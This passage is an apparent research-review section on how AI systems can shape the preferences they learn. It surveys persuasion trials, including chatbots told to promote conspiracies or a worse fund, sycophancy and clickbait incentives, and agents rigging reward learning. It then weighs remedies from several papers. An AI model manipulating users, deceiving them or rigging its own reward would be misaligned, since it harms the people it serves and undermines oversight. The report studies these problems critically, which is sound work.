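Deployed assistants already show a milder form of approval-seeking called sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five assistants, and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. A sycophantic AI adapts to the person, so it doesn't need to change her, but it could slow a change that would otherwise happen. If Rob praises every hotel Alice has liked, she may have less reason to reconsider her tastes.

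### How long persuasion lasts

Persuasion trials show how strongly current models can influence real people when instructed to. In the largest part of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 15 minutes. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters and professional canvassers.

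Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 answered. In their original conversations, the AI had moved opinion 12.9 points more than a neutral chat did, and 1.9 points of that remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

These are attitudes to policies, which combine what a person values with what she believes a policy would do. The AI probably mainly changed people's beliefs. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the effect, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

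Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much of a £1 bonus people chose to donate after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

This fading matters for the theory of influence incentives because the theorem about the real-time objective assumes that a person who has changed can't change back. If most of the effect of a conversation wears off within a year, the AI would have to keep persuading her, giving up some reward each time, and a one-off campaign looks much less worthwhile. Repeated persuasion could still be worthwhile for an assistant that talks to her every day. These trials did not test this, because the AI had only one conversation on each issue.

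### Changing a choice without changing a preference

Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund paid more in every possible outcome. When the researchers told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that a bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

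The chatbot left these people with a false idea of which fund would pay more. Presumably hardly any of them had come to prefer less money, so an AI that inferred their preferences from their choices would get them wrong. If Rob had given the advice himself, he could mistake its effect on Alice's choices for evidence about her preferences.

Advice can also change people's behaviour without changing their view of the facts. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, ran a trial with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their own finances. The AI generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty about inflation and their explanations of it largely unchanged. Gorodnichenko and Heil suggest that households may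 know what will happen without knowing what to do about it. If so, the AI gave people a way to get something they already wanted.

Conspiracy theories seem a better test of a lasting change in outlook. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory, and it could shift belief substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against.

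This higher trust looks a little like the converted viewer's approval of the system in the DR-MDP example. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief, so these participants had not come to reject evidence against the conspiracies. The model was also far less effective at promoting conspiracies when it was told to give only accurate information than when it was allowed to lie. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

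Support for a political candidate is closer to a preference, because voters have to rank the alternatives. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that chatbot conversations of about six minutes moved Americans' support for presidential candidates by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. According to its headline, the chatbots did this by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts, so even here much of the change may have been in voters' beliefs about the candidates.

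### Influence in everyday use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

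Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on the policy by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation.

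The covert chatbot could make its arguments only when the subject came up, so some users may have seen few of them. The trial is therefore a better measure of how much influence such a chatbot would have in practice than of how persuasive each hidden argument was. It is also a poor guide to the influence of an assistant that acts for people. Rob can influence Alice by choosing which hotels she sees, even if she never brings up the subject.

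*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. For ten days, the researchers reordered the feeds of 1,256 users to show more or fewer posts expressing hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. Either change shifted how users felt about the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers chose whether users saw more or fewer of these posts, so the result shows that a feed can change people's feelings, but not that an engagement-maximising system would learn to do it.

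Another approach is to take the AI away, which gives a rough picture of how people would develop without it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 active ChatGPT users, comparing a group that gave up AI assistants for 14 days with a group that gave them up for one day. Those who stopped for longer became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again.

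The participants had used AI mostly for practical tasks, and some reported that without it they asked other people for help. Zhao and colleagues measured well-being and behaviour, not preferences, but their experiment suggests that an assistant may change how people live without trying to persuade them. A similar trial could also measure how preferences evolve naturally if researchers asked people what they wanted before, during and after the break.

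Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in persuasion studies have not appeared outside them. If AI persuasion is as strong as the studies suggest, political campaigns and intelligence agencies should be using it with visible results. This argument is reasonable against very large effects but weaker against small ones, which would be hard to notice without a comparison group even if they reached millions of people.

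### Have people become more predictable?

The persuasion trials measured whether people moved in a chosen direction, not whether they became easier to predict. In the fund experiment, a chatbot promoting the worse fund changed many investors' choices but made them hardly any easier to predict. Without the chatbot, a guess that every investor would choose correctly would have been right 64% of the time. With it, a guess that every investor would choose wrongly would have been right 66% of the time.

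Some evidence suggests that AI can instead make people less sure of their opinions, which probably makes them harder to predict. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI to either strengthen or weaken people's existing views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations consistently left people less confident in their views, for up to 21 days, and there was no sign that the AI could make them more confident.

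This counts against the simplest version of Russell's worry, in which a system makes people predictable by hardening opinions they already hold. But the trial involved short conversations in which the AI followed instructions. A system rewarded for predictability over several years could use other methods, such as forming habits or narrowing people's options. To test Russell's claim properly, researchers would have to compare a system rewarded when its users are predictable with one that isn't, and measure how well an independent model could forecast each group's choices over time.

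### Making people easier to learn from

Researchers have also influenced people openly so that an AI can understand them better. An AI learning from comparisons has to assume some rule linking a person's answers to her reward function, and if people follow a different rule, the AI learns the wrong rewards. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed how people answer instead of taking the usual approach of looking for a rule that describes people better.

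Participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a simple game where each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. Suppose one clip shows the vehicle making three moves directly away from the destination and picking up a coin, while the other shows three moves along the shortest route and no coin. The first clip scores −2 and the second −3, so a rule that adds up the points favours the first. A rule based on regret, meaning how far the moves fall short of the best possible play, favours the second. The second clip's regret is 0. The first clip's is 5, because the vehicle wastes three moves going away and needs three more to get back, and the coin recovers only one of those six points.

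The researchers tried displaying these quantities beside the clips, teaching people to calculate them, and rewording the question. Each method brought answers closer to at least one of the intended rules. Everyone had learned the same scoring system beforehand, so the methods changed how people expressed their preferences, not the preferences themselves.

The change did not always last into the next task. When people trained on one game moved to another, those who learned to add up points still answered more in line with that rule, but those who learned the regret rule did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder calculation tired the regret group.

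More orderly answers did not always help the AI either. When people were trained in the regret rule, the AI more often learned to play nearly perfectly from their answers. When they were trained in the points rule, their answers fitted that rule better, but the AI learned comparatively poorly from them. The researchers could see this only because they had set the true rewards themselves. If Rob trained Alice to describe her tastes in a form he could process, nobody would have a correct answer to check his conclusions against.

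In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) change the situation people are in rather than their answers. A robot and a person take turns preparing a meal, and only the person knows which of 30 recipes they are making. Many recipes begin with the same steps, so the robot learns very little from watching the person fetch an onion. The robot looks ahead for what Ghose and colleagues call *critical decision points*, where people with different goals would do different things next.

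A robot helping a woman cook may be unsure whether she is making a salad or a stew. It fetches the remaining ingredients that both recipes need, which leaves her to decide where to put the kale. If she puts it in the pan, she is probably making stew, and if she puts it in the bowl, she is probably making salad. Suppose the robot initially thinks the two are equally likely, and that nine in ten people making stew would use the pan, but only one in ten making salad would. Seeing her use the pan would then raise the probability of stew to 90%. The robot weighs the value of this information against progress on the meal, so it doesn't waste her time on experiments.

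Ghose and colleagues found that the robot identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than existing methods. It influences what people do without needing to change what they want. In the cooking task, people benefit directly because the robot can start helping sooner.

The same method works in hide-and-seek, where the robot steers the person towards places where her next move reveals her strategy, and then catches her sooner. Being easy to learn from helps her only if the robot uses what it learns on her behalf. The method also assumes that her goal stays the same throughout the task. If she puts the kale in the pan and then decides she would rather have salad, the robot will still be confident that she wants stew and will keep helping her make it.

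## Ways to keep an AI from steering the preferences it learns

The experiments above tested two remedies. Context swapping stopped simple learners from cheating but failed in a simulation of news readers. A penalty on shifts in users' preferences worked in a simulation whose designers knew how people's choices depended on their preferences. Other proposals change how far ahead an AI looks, whose preferences are used to score its actions, or which of its effects count towards its reward. To rescue the argument that changing preferences keep an AI uncertain, a remedy must remove Rob's reason to steer Alice while leaving him a reason to keep learning from her.

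### Looking less far ahead

The simplest remedy is to shorten the AI's planning horizon. Carroll and colleagues find that this affects influence in three ways, only two of which help.

An AI that looks fewer steps ahead can discover fewer ways to influence people. If Rob would need twenty conversations to win Alice over to chain hotels, but his training covers only ten steps at a time, he can never finish persuading her. A shorter horizon also leaves the AI less time to recover what it gives up while influencing someone, as in the conspiracy example.

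The third effect works the other way, because a short horizon can miss later harms, such as the distrust that clickbait causes. Suppose, with numbers invented for this report, that a reader spends 5 minutes on an ordinary news story and 8 on a clickbait story, but only 1 minute on each story after clickbait has disappointed her. A service that maximizes her reading time on just the next story picks clickbait and gets 17 minutes from her over ten stories. A service that maximizes her total time over all ten shows her nine news stories and then clickbait, and gets 53 minutes.

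Even the longer horizon protects her trust only until the last story that counts. If the service looked ten stories ahead again before each choice, it would never reach the last story and would show her news every time. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but they warn that such a system might also learn how to addict its users.

No single horizon is safe against every kind of influence. In one example that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influencing a person reduces the AI's reward for two steps, then brings a high reward that gradually shrinks. Influence is worthwhile only on horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

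Designers may also be wrong about how far ahead their system optimizes. Some recommender systems choose one item at a time but rank items by a predicted long-term measure, such as how long the user will stay in the session. The correct prediction depends on what the system will show next. If a company keeps retraining the predictor on data from the latest version of the system, each round evaluates the system's current behaviour and then improves on it, which is a standard way of finding the best long-run policy. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, the system's real horizon is the longest horizon among the measures it uses. They add that nobody has studied how much the messiness of real services weakens this effect.

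If Rob plans only one step ahead, he has no reason to halt the drift in Alice's preferences, and he keeps tracking what she currently wants. But he undervalues her answers, because when a question would improve the next fifty bookings, he counts only the benefit to the first. He therefore asks less often than a far-sighted assistant would.

### Scoring by the preferences people would have had

Designers can leave the horizon alone and change whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues' *natural shifts* objective scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time if the AI had done nothing:

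Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ if the AI does nothing) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The viewer in the conspiracy example would keep his original outlook without the system, so converting him scores −100 at every step, however pleased he is afterwards. The objective also avoids locking in a person's initial preferences, because its target changes whenever the person would have changed without the system.

Under this objective, Rob does best in the random-step model by letting Alice's preferences drift and watching her closely. When his target was her actual preferences, halting the drift reduced his total loss by about 100 over 1,000 periods. Now his target is the preferences she would have had if the drift had continued, and once he halts it, she can't tell him what those would be. His variance then grows by 0.01 every period, and his total loss comes to about 5,000, compared with 105 if he lets her drift.

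The objective still permits some bad influence. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. He keeps his ambition if the AI does nothing, so an AI that scores outcomes by this ambition pushes him into poetry and ignores his misery there. The news reader would never lose her trust in the service if it showed her ordinary news, so the objective scores every story by the tastes of a reader who still trusts it. Clickbait scores highest each time, even as the real reader gives up on the service.

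It can also make Rob dismiss requests that his own help made possible. Suppose he once booked Alice a jazz weekend, and she now loves jazz, which she would never have discovered alone. More jazz is worth nothing according to the preferences she would have had without him. If she asks for it, Rob can attribute her request to his influence and ignore it.

### Forbidding influence

Carroll and colleagues' *constrained* objective is stricter. It picks the policy with the highest real-time reward, but only from policies that leave every probability in the natural evolution of the person's preferences unchanged. Under this objective, Rob may not convert Alice or halt her drift, so he keeps learning her preferences as they change.

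Almost anything useful an AI does has some effect on what people want. If booking a seaside hotel raises the chance that Alice will come to love the sea by even one in a million, the condition rules out the booking. It may also rule out asking her what she wants, since the evidence that Kanwal and Tran review suggests that asking people a question helps form their answer. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only optimal behaviour under the constrained objective.

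*ParetoUD*, another of their proposals, permits influence that nobody could object to. It compares a policy with inaction from the standpoint of every reward function the person could reach. The policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

expected total reward under the policy ≥ expected total reward under inaction, for every reachable θ.

Among the policies that pass the test, the AI chooses a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy scores higher on one reward function without scoring lower on another. The test extends Pettigrew's suggestion that a nudge should be one that people judge beneficial both before and after it.

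In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could talk Taylor into either career. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but both future selves and the undecided Taylor think staying undecided is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore permits the AI to encourage either choice.

Few cases work out this well. In the conspiracy example, showing a conspiracy video always scores 110 lower than doing nothing, judged by the viewer's original outlook. Any policy that ever shows one therefore fails, which leaves only inaction. The numbers are the same for Diana, who is tired now but would be glad of a nudge to exercise once she was energised, so her AI trainer is never allowed to nudge her.

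ParetoUD so often ends in inaction because it rules out any action the person would object to in some state of mind they could reach, however unlikely that state is. A more persuasive AI could bring about more states of mind, which adds more possible objections. If Rob could talk Alice into hating travel, ParetoUD would rule out every hotel, because Alice would object to all of them in that state of mind.

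The test can also be too lax. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie that the AI could produce rates this at least as highly as inaction, so ParetoUD permits it, even though Charlie ends up more worried and still short of his target. Carroll and colleagues mark this case as hard to assess.

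ParetoUD also gives Rob little reason to keep learning from Alice. It permits the same policies whichever of her possible preferences she currently holds, so once Rob knew all of those preferences, learning that she had switched from one to another would not change which policies he may follow.

Here is what each objective leads an AI to do in three of the examples:

| Objective | Viewer with his original outlook | Derek | News reader |
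|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of one step | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait |
| Constrained | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows ordinary news |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows ordinary news |

In the last two rows, which look best, the system never acts. Kanwal and Tran object that this kind of caution makes alignment trivial. Carroll and colleagues answer that if a system has no unambiguously good action available, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all. That is a fair question about a feed of conspiracy videos, but the same reasoning would also count against most tutors and therapists, whose clients pay to be influenced.

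### What would have happened without the AI?

The last three objectives all compare the AI with inaction, so someone has to define inaction, even for a news service that must always show something. Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, because a service that ranked stories by readers' votes would probably show it by default, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran think the right comparison depends on the setting, so for a tutoring system it might be a human tutor. They also point out that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing course involves addiction or discrimination, because an AI that preserved that course would preserve the harm.

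The comparison becomes even harder when AI is widespread. Suppose Alice uses five AI services that all promote the same hotel chain, and any four would be enough to make her prefer it. If any one service were removed, she would still come to prefer the chain. Comparing her preferences with and without that service would therefore show no effect, even though the services together changed them.

Comparing her with an Alice who had none of the five would reveal this, but nobody can observe that Alice. Her friends, her employer and the newspapers she reads would have used AI too, and if she has had an assistant since childhood, she has no earlier preferences to start from. Researchers can persuade a few hundred people to give up AI for two weeks, but they can't take it away from everyone for twenty years. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, and conclude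 that designers should be most cautious about influence where inaction is hardest to define.

### Choosing which answer to learn

The learning procedure can also let an AI influence the preferences it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. Such an agent may gain by controlling what it learns.

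In one example, a child can't decide between banking and medicine, and asks one parent. The answer settles which career the child will value from then on. Reward is easier to earn in banking, which yields 10, than in medicine, which yields 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking the mother and is choosing its own reward function.

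Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it should expect, on average, to end up with. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the agent's control fix how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the agent's experience serves only as evidence about those facts. In symbols,

P(R | history) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history),

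where μ stands for each way the environment might be. Whether the child's process meets these definitions depends on what it believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Kind of learning |
|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Influenceable, but not riggable |

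In the third case, the child can't push the result towards banking, because the odds are even whichever parent it asks. But suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then makes banking right by asking her or medicine right by asking him, since no earlier fact settled which career was right.

An agent can exploit even this kind of process. In another of their examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides which side it plays. It gets a reward if it wins, but it can first reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. White and black remain equally likely to be the side whose win earns the reward, so the process isn't riggable. The agent still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

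Riggable processes are worse, since an agent may choose an action that is sure to lose reward under every reward function it is considering. Suppose only the father is at home and he would say "doctor", but the child can nag him into saying "banker". Nagging lowers the child's reward by 2 in either career. The child ends up with 8 as a banker if it nags and 1 as a doctor if it doesn't, so it nags, even though nagging is a pure loss under both reward functions.

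An uninfluenceable learning process prevents all of this, because the agent can find out which reward function is right but can't change which one is right. Armstrong and colleagues also show how to convert any learning process into an uninfluenceable one, by setting the target to whatever the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy.

If Rob can change Alice's current preferences, they can't be the target of an uninfluenceable learning process. His designers would need a target he can't change, such as her preferences on the first day. Rob would then finish learning, and until he did, he would still gain by keeping her tastes from changing. The guarantee that he can't influence the target therefore doesn't stop him from influencing Alice. If the target is instead what Alice would have wanted without Rob, he keeps learning as new facts about it arrive, but his designers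 again face the difficulty of defining what she would have wanted.

### Ignoring gains made through people's preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the reward for influencing preferences without having to decide which preferences are right. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Few people would want a company to write down which beliefs its recommender system should promote, but the company could ensure that the system gains nothing by changing them.

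An action can raise an AI's reward by satisfying a person's current preferences or by changing them. Suppose a video service can show a viewer a documentary, worth 5 to him now, or a rant, worth 3 now. The rant would also change his tastes so that later videos were worth 4 more in total. An ordinary objective counts both effects, so it scores the rant higher, by 7 to 5. A path-specific objective scores each action as if the viewer's tastes developed as they would under some default action. This removes the extra 4, so the documentary scores higher, by 5 to 3.

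Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI trained this way has no *instrumental control incentive* over the delicate part of the world, meaning that it gains nothing by controlling that part as a means to reward. Rob would therefore have no reason to halt Alice's drift for the sake of reward, and no penalty to avoid by halting it, because the objective ignores changes in her preferences instead of penalising them. He also recalculates from her actual preferences at each decision, so his target changes as they do and he keeps learning. Of the proposals so far, this one fits the argument from changing preferences best.

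But removing an incentive to influence people doesn't prevent influence. If the rant were worth 6 to the viewer now, the service would show it for that reason alone, and his tastes would change just as much. The service would still have an influence incentive as Carroll and colleagues define it, because its best policy changes him. But it would have no control incentive as Farquhar and colleagues define it, because the change isn't what makes the policy best.

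The objective also leaves out harm that comes through the person's preferences. Clickbait does harm when the reader loses trust in the service. If the service treats her attitude toward the service as delicate, it no longer counts that harm and again ranks clickbait above news.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add that the method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut even when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are subject to many competing influences. Stability seems less likely when one service has the same side effect on millions of people every day.

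Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news readers, who grow more interested in whatever they see. Carroll and colleagues think the results suggest that many real settings are not stable. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a setting is stable. Designers also can't measure path-specific effects by experiment beyond a single time step, so they need a reliable model of how people would have changed.

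### Governing influence instead of preventing it

By contrast, Kanwal and Tran hold that AI systems inevitably shape what people want and that this isn't bad in itself. They conclude that designers should decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

An AI could be guided by what people think about their own preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of attitude. *Meta-preferences* are about which preferences to have, as when someone has racist instincts and wishes she didn't. *Preference-change preferences* are about how one's preferences form. Alice may want to enjoy vegetables more and welcome Rob's recipes for that reason, but object if he uses subliminal messages instead. An objective based on what she would have wanted without Rob assigns no value to her learning to like vegetables. An AI that took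 her meta-preferences into account could help her learn to like them.

Franklin and colleagues draw on several accounts of when influence becomes manipulation. On one account, subliminal influence interferes with people's autonomy because they can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. On another, influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Asking what a person would want after calm, informed reflection doesn't remove the need for meta-preferences, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, if Alice mildly wishes she liked opera, that doesn't justify Rob hiding her pop records.

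In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran try to turn such attitudes into limits on an AI. The AI tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being over time, but may use only policies that meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it limits | How it might apply to Rob |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict among a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values | He doesn't tempt Alice with burgers while she is trying to eat well |
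| Reflective endorsement | How much she would object at the end, looking back | She doesn't come to regret a year of his bookings |
| Bounded influence | How far and how fast her preferences move from a baseline | He may suggest a new kind of hotel, but not remake her tastes in a month |
| Epistemic integrity | Any growth in the factual errors behind her preferences | He doesn't tell her that the seaside hotels are full when they aren't |
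| Empowerment under uncertainty | The loss of future options while he is unsure what she wants | He avoids non-refundable rooms |

Bounded influence relaxes the constrained objective by allowing a set amount of departure from the baseline, both at each step and in total, so the AI can give ordinary help without necessarily violating the limit. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline and the size of the allowance to further research.

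As they define it, this condition misses the influence that matters most to the argument from changing preferences, because it compares a person's *expected* preferences with the AI to her expected preferences under the baseline. In the random-step model, Alice is equally likely to drift either way, so without Rob her expected future preference is her present one. If Rob freezes her tastes, her expected future preference stays the same, so the measured distance is zero even though he has removed all her drift.

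The other conditions may not stop Rob from freezing Alice's tastes. The frozen Alice would probably endorse the result, and Rob could bring it about without telling her anything false or setting her wants against her values. Only the last condition clearly counts against narrowing how she might develop, and Kanwal and Tran give no formula for it. That condition also matters less as Rob becomes surer of what she wants, and freezing her tastes makes him surer. Designers could close this gap by comparing the whole range of ways she might change, as the constrained objective does, and allowing some tolerance.

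If designers did so, Rob would still need to learn what Alice wants today, how it fits with her longer-term commitments, and which changes in herself she would welcome. All of these can shift over time.

### Can an AI shape those preferences too?

An AI that can change what people like can probably also change how they feel about being changed, so a viewer it has converted may approve of how it converted him. Reflective endorsement is especially vulnerable to this because it relies on the person's judgement after the AI has influenced them. The AI might not even need to change anyone. Franklin and colleagues note that people resolve conflicts among their preferences differently depending on their circumstances, their social surroundings and how someone presents the issue, so Rob could get Alice's permission by asking on an evening when she is likely to agree.

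A defender of Constructive Alignment can reply that its conditions apply together. The viewer's approval isn't enough if the system changed his preferences too much or too fast, or persuaded him with falsehoods. Designers set those limits, so the system can't relax them by persuading him. They can also apply the same conditions to changes in meta-preferences, asking whether a person would accept how their meta-preferences changed, both before and after the change.

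The fact that someone shaped a preference doesn't discredit it either. Kanwal and Tran point to moral education, which deliberately cultivates values such as fairness and tolerance. If any influence at all made people's standards worthless, nobody's standards would count, even without AI.

This reply is strong against an AI that changes people's standards quickly or by deceit, but weaker against one that does so slowly and honestly, because somebody still has to judge whether the new standards are acceptable. If the judgment is based on Alice's earlier standards, Rob may hold her to them long after she has sensibly revised them. If other people judge, they will have to revise the limits as they learn more, and Rob will have to accept their revisions even when they conflict with his own estimate of what Alice wants.
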